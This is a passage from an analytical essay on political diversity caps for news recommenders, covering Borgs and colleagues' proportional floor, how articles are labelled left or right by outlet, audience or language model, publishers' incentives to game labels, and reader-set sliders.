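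The size of that effect is hard to believe. On average, only 0.63% of non-subscribers subscribed in a given week, and a chance of 0.63% cannot fall by 1.6 percentage points. The estimate comes from a linear model, which can produce impossible values. It also describes readers whose clicking responded to the election, and they may already have been more likely to subscribe than others. When Yan and Miller added up the effects over three weeks and corrected for the number of tests, they could not distinguish any of the totals from zero. The evidence on cancellations is weaker still, because the election shifted subscribers' reading too little to give a reliable estimate. There is better evidence that attention rose without any gain in subscriptions, which is enough reason to doubt that clicks measure a feed's value to this kind of publisher.

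Yan and Miller's results don't show that a political cap's benefits make up for its drawbacks. A cap limits how many articles come from each political side, but their most striking results concern tone. In this newspaper, hostile language was almost unrelated to whether an article leaned left or right, so replacing some of one side's articles with the other's would not have made a feed noticeably calmer.

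They also found that, on economics, globalisation and the environment, readers read more articles from the side opposite their earlier leaning in weeks when the newspaper published more of them, and that this reading rose at least as much as the supply. If readers elsewhere behaved the same way, the gap in click rates between the two sides would be smaller than r's, and a recommender would lose fewer clicks under a cap. But these were registered readers of a respected national newspaper with a politically mixed audience, and editors chose nearly everything on its pages. Committed partisans scrolling through a social media feed may be less receptive to articles from the other side.

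## Should everyone face the same cap?

A 75% cap limits every committed partisan equally, whether their side has most of a platform's readers or only a few. In 2023 Borgs and colleagues objected to fixed limits and proposed a minimum that depends on what the average reader sees. Under their rule, readers on the larger side see less of the other side than readers on the smaller side do. Whether this is fairer than a fixed cap depends on what a platform owes its readers.

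### The objection to fixed limits

Someone has to set the numbers for fixed limits, and a large platform carries far more than two kinds of content. Borgs and colleagues ask how the limits for fashion should compare with those for major world events, and they expect that deciding this would be divisive and controversial for any regulator. They also see little sense in making everyone look at a category that no reader wants.

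This is a stronger objection to floors than to caps. A site that sets a floor for each of 18 categories has to choose 18 numbers, and every floor takes up space in every feed. A site that caps two political sides needs only one number, and each side has readers who want its articles. But a political rule also needs floors if some articles count as neutral.

Borgs and colleagues replace the list of limits with one number. Each category's limit then follows from the average share the platform gives that category across all readers.

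### Keeping every reader near the average

Their first attempt requires each reader's share of each category to be within Δ of the average share. Suppose a platform has 100 readers, 70 in the majority and 30 in the minority, who all click on everything from their own side and nothing from the other. With full personalisation, 70% of all recommendations come from the majority's side. Each majority reader's share is then 30 percentage points from the average, and each minority reader's share is 70 points from it.

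If Δ is 0.2, the feeds that get the most clicks still show majority readers only their own side, while minority readers get 71% majority content and 29% from their own side. The average rises to 91% majority content. Majority readers are 9 points from that average, and minority readers are exactly 20 points from it, the most the cap allows.

To bring the feeds together, the platform has to show some readers articles they don't want, and it loses fewer clicks by changing 30 feeds than by changing 70. It therefore changes the minority's feeds and gets about 79 clicks per 100 recommendations, compared with 50 if it changed the majority's. Borgs and colleagues call this result "tyranny of the majority". It also fails as a remedy for filter bubbles, since 70 of the 100 readers still see nothing from the other side.

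Minority readers may be worse off even before a cap applies. For one kind of learning algorithm, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that majority users get their favourite items while minority users get popular items that don't match their strongest preferences.

### A floor that follows the average

The second proposal sets a minimum for each category:

reader's share of a category ≥ γ × average share of that category among all readers

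The number γ ranges from 0, which sets no limit, to 1, which gives everyone the same mix. If nobody sees a category, its average is zero and so is its floor.

With γ at 0.5, minority readers among the same 100 must get at least 35% majority content (half of 70%), and majority readers at least 15% minority content (half of 30%). Borgs and colleagues compare this to a community forum whose members spend part of their time listening to the whole group and the rest in smaller groups on topics of their own. Half of each feed has the same 70–30 mix as the whole platform, and the other half comes entirely from the reader's own side.

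| Rule | Majority reader, own side / other side | Minority reader, own side / other side | Majority content in all feeds together | Clicks per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 70% | 100 |
| Within 0.2 of the average | 100% / 0% | 29% / 71% | 91% | 79 |
| At least half the average | 85% / 15% | 65% / 35% | 70% | 79 |
| 75% cap on each side | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 60% | 75 |

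The last two rules reduce exposure polarisation by the same amount, leaving a 50-percentage-point difference between the two reader groups in the share of majority content. A Δ of 0.35 would leave the same difference. Majority readers' feeds would not change, each minority reader would get an even split, and the platform would get 85 clicks. So for a given difference between feeds, the platform gets more clicks when more of the change falls on the smaller group.

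The floor also works better than a cap when some articles are neutral. Suppose 60% of all recommendations are neutral, 28% come from the majority's side and 12% from the minority's. With γ at 0.5, every reader must get at least 14% of their recommendations from the majority's side and 6% from the minority's. A 75% cap alone would not guarantee a minimum from either side.

### Equal shares or proportional shares

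If fairness means every reader accepts the same amount of unwanted content, the fixed cap is fairer. It gives everyone 25% from the other side, whereas the floor gives minority readers 35% and majority readers 15%. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue only that their floor shares the burden far more equally than the Δ rule does. The floor's extra clicks are not a reason to prefer it, because a fixed cap of 79% would also get 79 clicks, with 21% from the other side for everyone.

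The case for the floor is that a feed should reflect the public as it is. Karppinen's *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity* describes several standards of media diversity that the media scholar Denis McQuail distinguished in 2007. They include *reflection*, where the media represent political and social differences in proportion to their presence in society, and *equality*, where every group and point of view gets equal access, however popular it is. The floor is close to reflection, and a fixed cap is closer to equality.

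The two standards differ most when one side is very small. If the minority has five of the 100 readers and γ is 0.5, those five see 47.5% majority content, and everyone else sees 2.5% minority content. Karppinen warns that proportional representation tends to reinforce the status quo and keep marginal voices marginal. Under a 75% cap with two groups, the side with five readers would get a quarter of everyone else's feed. That might be welcome for a small opposition party, but not for a movement built on harassment. Borgs and colleagues admit that their rule does not distinguish a protected minority from a hate group or a group of trolls. They suggest that the limits might scale non-linearly with group size.

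The floor is also based only on what the platform shows its own readers, who may differ from the country's voters. Like a limit on the risk difference, it allows a lean shared by all feeds, so a platform that gave every user 90% right-wing content would satisfy the floor at any value of γ.

A regulator could instead use an outside reference point, such as the parties' seats in parliament. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library. The interviewees described mirroring the world, for instance by representing parties roughly as they are in government, but also countering it by giving space to political outsiders. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that no reference point is neutral and that an organisation has to decide which kind of diversity it wants.

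A third possible standard is that every reader loses the same number of clicks. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), which concerns filters for unwanted recommendations in general, notes that a single threshold affects groups of users differently and suggests setting it separately for each person. A political cap also affects readers unevenly. At 75%, reader r, the committed Republican, loses six times as many clicks as Maya, whose preference is mild. For each to lose 2.5 clicks per 100 slots, the platform would have to set r's cap at about 92% and Maya's at 50%. The strongest partisans would then keep the most one-sided feeds, which would defeat the purpose of the cap.

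### Meeting the floor by dropping a side

The floor falls to zero for content that nobody sees, and a platform can exploit this. In the 70–30 example, it could show everyone only majority content, losing every click from the minority but keeping all 70 from the majority. If it shows both sides, it gets 100 − 42γ clicks, which is less than 70 once γ is above about 0.71. Above that point, a platform that maximises clicks drops the minority's side. At γ = 0.7 minority readers still get 51% of their feed from their own side, and at γ = 0.75 they get none.

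The threshold is 1/(2m), where m is the majority's share of readers. It is at least ½ however large the majority, which fits the condition γ ≤ ½ in Borgs and colleagues' theorem.

But their example assumes that both groups care equally strongly. Suppose instead that majority readers' click rate is 30 percentage points higher for their own side than for the other, and minority readers' only 10 points higher. With γ at 0.5, showing both sides loses 4.2 clicks per 100 recommendations compared with full personalisation, while showing everyone only the majority's side loses 3. A floor that looked safe would therefore lead the platform to remove the minority's side, because minority readers' preference is mild. A fixed cap does not create this incentive, because it does not depend on what other readers see.

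*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) treats filter bubbles and homogenisation as separate problems. According to the paper, a filter bubble grows stronger as people with different tastes have less in common in what they consume, and homogenisation grows stronger as they have more in common. A high γ can replace a filter bubble with homogenisation.

Work since 2023 has mostly developed related ideas instead of this floor, but some of it could close the loophole. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each person a chosen fraction of the largest reward they could get. It covers decisions that everyone shares, such as a television channel's schedule, which corresponds to γ = 1. With the 70–30 audience, a channel that maximised total clicks would show only majority programmes. If it had to give every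 viewer at least 30% of their best possible reward, it would show 30% minority programmes. A platform that combined such a guarantee with the floor could not drop either side.

Borgs and colleagues suggest another goal, *Nash social welfare*, the geometric mean of everyone's rewards. If any reader gets nothing, the mean is zero, so a platform that maximised it would not abandon the minority. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) shows that a recommender would learn slowly under this goal. When N people share each choice, the regret after T rounds grows roughly as T to the power (N − 1)/N, and no algorithm can improve that exponent. For 100 people the exponent is 0.99, so, ignoring constants, even a million rounds would reduce the average regret per round by only about 13%.

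### Penalties instead of hard limits

In a second version of their rule, Borgs and colleagues let the platform fall short of the floor but penalise it for doing so. They add up the gaps between the floor and the actual share for each reader and category, then multiply the total by a penalty rate. The platform maximises clicks minus this penalty.

The rate determines who sees the other side, as well as how much of it they see. In the 70–30 example with γ at 0.5, let the rate be the number of clicks that the platform loses for each missing recommendation:

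- Below about 0.83 clicks, the platform personalises fully and pays.
- Between 0.83 and 1.4 clicks, it gives minority readers 41% majority content but still shows majority readers only their own side, and it pays for the majority's shortfall.
- Above 1.4 clicks, it gives both groups the same feeds as under the hard floor.

A moderate penalty therefore brings back the tyranny of the majority. Showing a minority reader more majority content reduces that reader's own shortfall. It also lowers the average share of minority content, and with it the floor that the feeds of 70 majority readers fall below. Adding minority content to a majority reader's feed raises the average and the floor, so the platform does this only when the penalty is higher.

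### Auditing what readers saw

Both versions so far require knowledge of the probabilities inside the recommender. A third uses only a log of what the platform showed each reader. At the end of a set period, the auditor calculates each category's share of what each reader was shown, compares it with γ times the average in the log, and charges the platform for any shortfall.

Borgs and colleagues have the auditor charge the penalty at the end of the period because a single recommendation is almost no evidence of a reader's mix. Chance still matters over short periods. If each recommendation to a minority reader has exactly a 35% probability of coming from the majority's side, the expected shortfall from chance alone is about 1.9 percentage points after 100 recommendations and 0.2 points after 10,000. The penalty has to grow with the length of the period, because the auditor charges it once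 while the clicks from a one-sided feed keep accumulating.

If an audit checks only totals, a platform could show one-sided feeds in the weeks before an election and make up the difference afterwards. The fixed cap that Celis and colleagues proposed applies to every slot, so it rules this out in principle, but it is harder to check.

The auditor also needs data on all readers, or a good sample of them, to work out the average. Other proposals need less data. Under the procedure in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020), the auditor only has to run the platform's algorithm on chosen inputs and observe the output, with no access to users or their personal data. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) has the auditor compare each user's feed with a baseline feed for the same user. This check doesn't depend on the size of any political side,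 but someone has to decide what the baseline contains.

### What the floor costs

Borgs and colleagues prove that a recommender can learn readers' tastes while obeying the floor. Their algorithm is a version of Upper Confidence Bound, which, like L₁-OFUL, tries options that could still turn out to be good. It keeps separate estimates for each reader but chooses all the feeds together, since every floor depends on the average. With n readers, k categories and T slots per reader, its total regret is at most on the order of n√(kT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For two categories, more than 100 readers and γ up to ½, they prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least n√T/900, so no method could do much better.

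At γ = 1 the bound drops to √(nkT), which for 100 readers is a tenth as large. The recommender then has only one mix to learn, and it learns from every reader's clicks. But that mix may suit many readers badly, and regret does not include this loss.

Borgs and colleagues used MovieLens film ratings to see how the floor might work with real tastes. They took 58 random users and 18 genres, and treated each user's average rating for a genre, divided by five, as the reward for recommending it. They calculated the best feeds with these preferences already known, so the test involved no learning.

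They first compared romance fans with thriller fans, as a model of a polarised public. The two groups' feeds grew more alike as γ rose and became identical at about 0.9. The feeds of horror and thriller fans, whose tastes are closer, became identical at about 0.6. With the penalty version, the loophole appeared in the horror and thriller feeds. As the penalty rate rose, the best policy was to recommend only one genre rather than incur the penalty, even when γ was small.

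The users' total reward fell only slightly. The loss was larger for romance and thriller fans than for horror and thriller fans, and larger still when all 18 genres were in use. Small losses are to be expected from this data. Someone who rates romances 4 on average and thrillers 3.5 can lose at most an eighth of their reward, and people mostly rate films they chose to watch, so a romance fan's thriller ratings probably come from thrillers that looked appealing. A partisan's click rates for the two political sides may differ much more than these ratings do. The reported loss is also a total across all users, so we can't tell from it whether the smaller group lost more. Borgs and colleagues recognise that filter bubbles in films are probably less harmful than those in political news.

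When readers disagree, a diversity rule can also interfere less with what they want to read, if it applies to the platform as a whole. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study rules that guarantee each item exposure across all users together. If half the users love one item and half love another, the platform can satisfy the rule by giving everyone their favourite. In a prototype recommender for scientific preprints, they found that guaranteeing papers exposure made users' recommendations less of a compromise when users' interests were more varied. But such a rule interferes little because it leaves each reader's bubble intact, as with Dana and Rob, whose one-sided feeds are balanced only when combined.

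A rule for the whole platform also does not specify which readers get the unpopular items. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the platform shows these items to users whose tastes it does not yet know, such as new arrivals. In the preprint test, users with little data got poor recommendations, but the exposure rule did not make those recommendations worse on average. A fixed cap gives a platform less room to shift unpopular items onto these users, because every reader's feed has to comply separately.

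## How are articles sorted into political groups?

Fixed caps, penalties and floors that follow the average all need a label that assigns each article to a political group. The label can come from the outlet that published the article, the people who share it, or the text itself. These methods often give the same article different labels. Wrong labels can also do damage out of proportion to their number, because a recommender that maximises clicks tends to pick the mislabelled articles.

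### Labelling by outlet

The easiest method is to give every article its outlet's rating. The scores that Liu and colleagues used come from AllSides, a site that rates both outlets and individual articles as left, centre or right. Its in-house experts agree on the ratings over several rounds of review, as Chatterjee (2026) explains in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* The news aggregator Ground News averages an outlet's AllSides rating with those of two similar organisations.

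An article's AllSides label usually matches its outlet's. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites a 2020 check in which only 3.11% of individually rated articles had a different label from their outlet. Yet Braghieri and colleagues found that about 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. Three labels hide much of that variation, since a mildly left-leaning report and a strongly left-wing column both count as left. An outlet's reputation may also influence how experts rate its articles.

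Labels based on text alone look very different. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning US outlets, with at most 1,000 from each. A language model rated 8,381 of them neutral. Even if it rated every article from the centrist outlets neutral, it must have rated at least 38% of the rest neutral too.

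Labelling news by outlet can also make the same cap stricter for one side. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 408,464 episodes of US television news from 2013 to 2025. More than 90% of Fox News episodes were clearly conservative, but about 55% of MSNBC episodes were clearly liberal. Suppose a 75% cap sorted these episodes by station. A Fox viewer whose other 25% came at random from MSNBC would get about 14% clearly liberal episodes, while an MSNBC viewer whose other 25% came at random from Fox would get more than 22% clearly conservative ones.

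### Labelling by audience

An audience label depends on who follows a source or shares its articles. Facebook's classifier, for example, scored pages by their followers. In *Curation Bubbles* (2025), Green, McCabe and colleagues matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to US voter records. They scored outlets and stories by the politics of the people who shared them, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans).

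They also had human coders judge which party's supporters would like each of 1,000 stories. These judgements correlated at 0.75 with the stories' own audience scores and at 0.55 with the outlets' scores. The test put outlet scores at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately included extra stories whose audience differed from their outlet's.

Outlet scores were least reliable near the middle of the scale. An outlet gets an extreme score only if one side shares nearly all its stories, but it can get a moderate score from balanced stories or from a mixture of partisan ones. The *Wall Street Journal* scored a fairly moderate −0.34. The stories that Republicans shared most heavily were largely conservative opinion pieces, while those that Democrats shared most heavily were news reports that reflected badly on Republicans. The *New York Times* scored −0.59, and only 5% of its stories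 had a clearly different audience. One of these, an editorial denouncing the shooting of the Republican congressman Steve Scalise, scored +0.25.

Audience labels have other weaknesses. If Republicans avoid a newspaper because of its reputation, it will score as left-leaning whatever it prints. The Russian state broadcaster RT scored near zero because its politics don't fit the US party divide, so a cap based on audiences would treat it as neutral. A story also needs an audience before it can be scored. Green and colleagues left out Twitter stories with fewer than ten shares, but a recommender has to label new articles that nobody has shared yet.

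### Labelling by text

A language model can label an article as soon as it appears, but the models tested so far do poorly when judged against AllSides ratings. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 12,000 articles, split equally between left, centre and right. Guessing would get 33% right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 48%, and GPT-5 got 47.5%. All the commercial models labelled too many articles as centrist.

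Chatterjee trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on AllSides labels, which raised its score from 50 to 72 out of 100 on a measure that weights the three labels equally. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, found that GPT agreed best with human labels among models without special training, and that a trained version of the older model RoBERTa did best among models of its type.

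The instructions given to the model also affect the labels. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested GPT-4o on the collection from which Kennedy and colleagues drew their articles. It matched 62% of the labels with short instructions and 59% with a long list of signs of bias. On a newer set of short extracts, averaging 77 words, it matched only 41–45%. When the researchers asked for a longer explanation, the label changed for 8 of 60 articles. A rule that required only "labelling by AI" would therefore leave a platform a lot of freedom over how its articles are labelled.

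GPT-4o did best, at 68%, when its instructions listed the usual leanings of various outlets. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that models reproduced professional ratings of outlets with few errors, so they already contain much of this information. If a model can identify an article's outlet, the label it assigns to the text may partly reflect the outlet's usual leaning.

These scores probably understate how accurately models classify articles. AllSides' article labels nearly always match the outlet's, so a model that correctly recognises a neutral report in a left-leaning newspaper may be marked wrong. Two trained researchers who labelled 60 extracts for Wang and colleagues matched the outlet's label only 90% and 82% of the time. Like the models, they chose "centre" more often than it appeared in the outlet labels, and they rarely confused left with right. Newer models may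 be more accurate, but someone still has to decide whether the outlet or the text should determine the label.

Errors that favour one side are a bigger problem than random ones. Chatterjee found that an article's tone towards a partisan topic, such as Donald Trump or the Democratic Party, affected untrained models' labels two to three times as much as human experts' labels. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which models assigned different tones to identical phrases depending on the political target named. A model with these biases could label a conservative's criticism of Trump as left-leaning, and the article might then count towards the Democratic quarter of a Republican reader's feed.

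Human checks may not catch such mistakes. When Wang and colleagues showed 124 people GPT's label and explanation, the participants became more confident in their own decisions whether or not GPT's label matched the outlet's. The odds that participants switched to another label were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones.

### How wrong labels weaken a cap

Suppose a 75% cap gives reader r, the Republican in the earlier example, 25% Democratic-labelled articles. If 20% of those articles favour the Republican side, and the labels on the other 75% of r's articles are correct, the real share of opposing content is 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%.

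It also assumes that the recommender picks the mislabelled articles no more often than the rest, although r is more likely to click on them. Of the articles that really lean Democratic, r is most likely to click on D2, and does so 20% of the time. If r clicks on a mislabelled article 40% of the time, as with R2, a recommender that maximises clicks fills the whole Democratic quarter with articles like it. Clicks rise from 42.5 to 47.5 per 100 slots, and r sees nothing from the other side. An auditor who used the same labels would still count a 75–25 split and find no breach.

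For this to happen, the recommender only has to learn which "Democratic" articles r clicks on; it does not have to detect the error. One such article might resemble the Scalise editorial. A real site would have a limited supply of these, but many neutral reports from left-leaning outlets, which r may prefer to Democratic arguments. If articles are labelled by outlet, those reports could fill the Democratic quarter, just as neutral articles fill the gap left by a cap with three groups.

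Readers may also see something different from what the platform labelled. Xia and colleagues tested the news summaries built into the Chrome, Edge and Comet browsers. The summaries were less politically biased than the original for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. For Edge alone, the figures were 34% and 53%. An article can therefore count towards the opposing share but reach the reader as a neutral summary.

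### Extreme articles within a group

Even with perfect labels, a cap on two groups treats every article on one side as equivalent. The table shows two possible feeds of 20 articles for r, on a scale from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right):

| Feed | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Right-leaning share | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 75% | +0.5 |
| Extreme | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75% | +1.25 |

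Both feeds obey a 75% cap. If the Democratic reader d gets a mirror image of r's feed, the average positions of the two readers' feeds are 1.0 apart when the feeds are mild and 2.5 apart when they are extreme. Without a cap, two readers who saw only mild articles from their own sides would have feeds 2.0 apart, so capped feeds can be further apart than uncapped ones.

The average position can also mislead. If five articles at −2 replaced the five mild left-leaning articles in the extreme feed, the average would fall from +1.25 to +1.0, closer to the centre, even though the feed would no longer contain any moderate articles.

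In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, right-wing readers' rankings became more extreme even though the list's political balance stayed the same. Outlet labels cannot show a shift of this kind. Dutta and colleagues used a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), with 50 as neutral. The Fox programme *Hannity* scored 84.6, nearly twice as far from neutral as *Special Report*, on the same station, which scored 68.1.

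A platform could add a separate cap on articles at +2 and −2, since the greedy method that fills a capped feed can handle a group inside a larger one. The platform would then need labels that distinguish +1 from +2, and models already have difficulty assigning just three labels.

### Readers who lean left on some topics and right on others

A feed can be balanced overall but one-sided on every topic. Suppose a reader is conservative on immigration and liberal on health care, and each topic fills half the feed. If every immigration article is conservative and every health care article is liberal, the feed is split 50–50 and easily stays within the cap, but the reader never sees an opposing view on either topic.

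Recommenders often make the opposite mistake and select articles as if such a reader took the same side on everything. *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation* (Shivaram, Liu and colleagues, 2022) simulated readers who liked one side's articles on one topic and the other side's on a second. In each of the 45 pairs of topics used, 90% of the articles the recommender learned from were about the first topic and 10% about the second.

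A recommender built on the language model BERT predicted the reader's response correctly 68.2% of the time on the common topic and 49.8% on the rare one, which is no better than chance. A version trained only on articles about the rare topic was right 59.6% of the time on that topic, so the extra data about the reader's other views made the predictions worse. The cause was shared vocabulary, as with "baby" in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, but here the words were political, such as "socialist" and "right-wing".

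Shivaram and colleagues tried two remedies. One penalised the recommender for relying on words that reveal an article's politics regardless of topic. The other also trained it to predict headline words, so that it gave more weight to each topic's vocabulary. Together they raised accuracy on the rare topic to 55.2%, recovering just over half the loss, without reducing accuracy on the common one.

Even the version given the topics was right only about 60% of the time on the rare topic. Shivaram and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples and to most articles not being opinion pieces. Labelling articles by outlet may also have contributed, because a recommender can learn little from a neutral report labelled liberal.

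Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, use the political signals in articles to find what a reader has been missing. They tested their method on 1,000 simulated readers of the nine Pew types, with 14 topics and outlet labels from −2 to +2:

1. A neural network separates each article's numerical description into a part that predicts the outlet's politics and a part that does not.
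2. The political parts of the articles a reader has read are averaged, with more weight on those the reader was likelier to click on.
3. The method measures how far this profile is from nine "landmark" readers, one typical of each Pew type. These nine distances are the reader's political coordinates.
4. It finds the eight readers with the most opposite pattern of distances, and recommends articles that they and readers similar to them liked.

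The comparison was a standard recommender that suggests what similar readers liked:

| Measure | Standard recommender | Political coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 recommendations | 64 | 41 |
| Distance from the reader's past articles on the same topic (0 to 4) | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Spread across the five political positions (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The method worked for "devout and diverse" readers, who have mixed views, as well as for consistent partisans. It also mostly avoided replacing one extreme with another. When Earl and colleagues searched for opposite readers using only records of individual articles, "core conservatives" got 107 articles on technology, all scored −2. When the search used political coordinates, these readers got 46, averaging −0.91.

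The loss of 23 clicks per 100 is about three times the drop in r under a 75% cap, although the two figures come from different simulations. Earl and colleagues count the lower click rate as a success because they wanted to recommend articles that readers would not normally choose. A news site might use the method only to fill the opposing quarter of a capped feed, although they did not test this. Unlike a plain cap, the method guarantees no minimum share and requires a political profile of every reader.

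### Countries with many parties

Left and right labels suit the United States better than countries with many parties. As with three groups, capping each party at 75% of a feed would not guarantee space for any of them. A minimum of 5% for each of eight parties would reserve 40% of every feed.

A platform could instead sort the parties into a left bloc and a right bloc. A social democrat's feed could then be 75% from their own party and 25% from the most moderate party on the right, with nothing from the other six. Some parties also lean left on the economy and right on immigration, so either label would be wrong on one of those topics.

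Earl and colleagues suggest that their method could work in any language if the political alignment of news outlets is known. But their network learned only three labels (left, centre and right), so the method would have the same problem.

### Publishers' incentives

A cap gives publishers a financial interest in their labels. In the earlier example with 70 majority and 30 minority readers, a 75% cap raises the minority side's share of all recommendations from 30% to 40%. Outlets with that side's label can compete for a third more slots. If the cap exempts neutral articles, a centrist label may be worth even more.

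An outlet could profit most by carrying one side's label while publishing articles for the other side's readers. For example, an outlet labelled Democratic that published articles r clicked on 40% of the time would take the whole Democratic quarter of r's recommendations from D2.

Publishers could cheat each kind of label in a different way. A publisher could keep a moderate outlet rating by running balanced news reports while its columnists took one side. It could change an audience label by getting the other side's supporters to share its stories, or a text label by having a language model rewrite its summaries. When Kennedy and colleagues asked models for centrist summaries of 1,000 articles, another model rated between 89% and 97% of the results as centrist. A recommender that used only headlines and summaries would miss the slant in the full article.

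Frequent checks of full articles would make some of this harder. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), by Wang, Haider and colleagues, describes a tool that rates individual articles every day and uses the ratings to calculate an outlet's leaning on each topic. With such a tool, a publisher would have to change what it printed to change its rating. If it made its articles less slanted in response, readers would get less partisan news even where the cap did not limit what they were shown.

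## Who should set the cap?

Readers, publishers or governments could set the cap. Readers who set their own can remove it when it gets in their way, and a platform that earns money from clicks has a reason to set it loosely. A government could bind every platform, but it would then be regulating the political mix of people's news. The EU's Digital Services Act and a law that Australia passed in November 2026 more cautiously let users turn personalisation off, though this does not balance the news that personalisation selects.

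### Limits that readers set themselves

Kapoor and colleagues let readers set the cap in Balanced News, a 2018 news search site. By default, the site kept the liberal share of its feed between 20% and 80%, and readers could move both limits with sliders. Because there were only two sides, the default limits were equivalent to an 80% cap on each. The site showed an ordinary feed beside the limited one, with liberal links in blue and conservative links in red in both.

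A graph tracked the liberal share of both feeds. In one example, a new user clicks on five liberal articles in a row. The ordinary feed can then gradually become entirely liberal, while the limited one stops at 80%. The dashboard in a follow-up, *A dashboard for controlling polarization in personalization* (2019), also shows users the political leaning of the news they have been reading.

Kapoor and colleagues did not test the prototype on users, so it offers no evidence about where people would set the sliders or whether doing so would change what they read. They also doubted that asking users to set the limits would always be feasible or desirable, and they left open which limits would prevent a bubble without making readers dissatisfied.

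Autonomy is a good reason to let readers set the cap. With a slider, they can express what they want from the feed as a whole, which they can't do with a click. Somebody who opens every attack on the other party might still choose, if asked, to see fewer of them. A self-imposed cap respects that reader's wishes better than a bandit algorithm that learns only from clicks.

But the same reader can lift the cap in an angry moment. Readers with the strongest tastes, such as the committed Republican r, also have the most to gain by lifting it. If readers lift the caps that keep them from what they like, the caps that remain will mainly be those that make little difference to clicks. A site could delay any change by a day or a week, so that readers decide in advance rather than in the middle of an argument.

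### What readers did with sliders

Liu and colleagues tested sliders on people, but their sliders set a target instead of a limit. In late 2021 they recruited US voters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed data from 102 people who had passed a political knowledge test and later attention checks. Each participant answered questions on 11 topics, which gave the recommender a starting profile. Participants then voted articles up or down, one at a time, until they had cast 30 votes, which took about an hour.

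Half of the readers could only vote. The other half also had a page of sliders, which opened automatically after every five articles. Each topic had one slider showing the average political position of the articles the recommender ranked highest, and another showing how much of the list the topic took up. Moving a slider changed the ranking at once, so a reader could ask for more articles on taxes and more conservative ones on abortion.

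Liu and colleagues measured how extreme a feed was by the average distance of its top 200 articles from the political centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. They split participants into thirds by how extreme their feeds were at the start. The table shows how much this distance changed by the end:

| Feed at the start | Votes and sliders | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
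| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.01 |

Many readers with extreme feeds therefore used the sliders to move towards the centre, while voting alone hardly moved such feeds. Some readers with moderate feeds moved outwards, but the evidence for this is weaker. A rise of 0.15 in so small a group could easily be chance, and it is statistically significant only when compared with the fall among moderates who had no sliders. Each cell of the table holds about 17 people, and none of the differences between the two columns passes the stricter threshold that Liu and colleagues set to allow for running several tests.

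Feeds became less varied in both halves of the study. On a 0-to-1 measure of spread across the five political positions, the average fell by 0.17 with sliders and by 0.16 without them.

A feed can become more moderate and less varied at the same time. Suppose half the articles in a feed are at −2 and half are at +1, so their average distance from the centre is 1.5. If the reader moves to a feed where every article is at −1, the average distance falls to 1.0, but the right-leaning articles are gone. A cap is meant to prevent this loss, which a slider for the average position would allow.

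Among the third of readers with the most left-leaning feeds, the average feed started at about −1.9. Those with sliders moved their feeds 0.44 towards the centre, to roughly −1.5. A feed that is a quarter right-leaning can be no further left than −1.25 (three quarters at −2 and a quarter at +1). So even after these readers had moderated their own feeds, the average feed was still too one-sided to meet a rule that requires a quarter from the other side.

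Readers also misjudged what they had seen. Those with sliders and those without both agreed afterwards that their articles had been politically diverse. When Liu and colleagues showed the people without sliders a chart of those articles' positions, their agreement dropped substantially. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less, perhaps because the sliders took effort or because they saw more articles they disliked.

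These results give some support to a cap that is on by default but that readers may lift. Quite a few people will moderate an extreme feed if given a way to do so. But nobody in the study had a cap to lift, and readers left to themselves did not keep much variety. The participants were also paid to vote for an hour, which is a poor guide to how people use a feed over years. Such a cap would probably need a chart like the one Liu and colleagues used, since readers who believe their feed is already diverse have no reason to accept a limit.

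### Publishers and platforms

A newspaper could set the political mix of its recommendations just as it picks its front page, without asking its readers or the government. Editors at the New York Times already pick some of the stories its bandit algorithm may choose from, and they could add a minimum for each political side.

Some publishers have a formal duty to be balanced. The BBC's Royal Charter, for example, requires it to provide impartial news. When everyone got the same schedule, a regulator could judge a broadcaster's balance from its output as a whole. With personalised recommendations, the output can be balanced overall while each person gets a one-sided feed, as Dana and Rob do. A cap on each reader's feed is one way to apply that duty to personalised news. It would not satisfy everyone who works under such a duty, because some of the people Vrijenhoek and colleagues interviewed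 wanted to give space to political outsiders, which a cap on two sides does not do.

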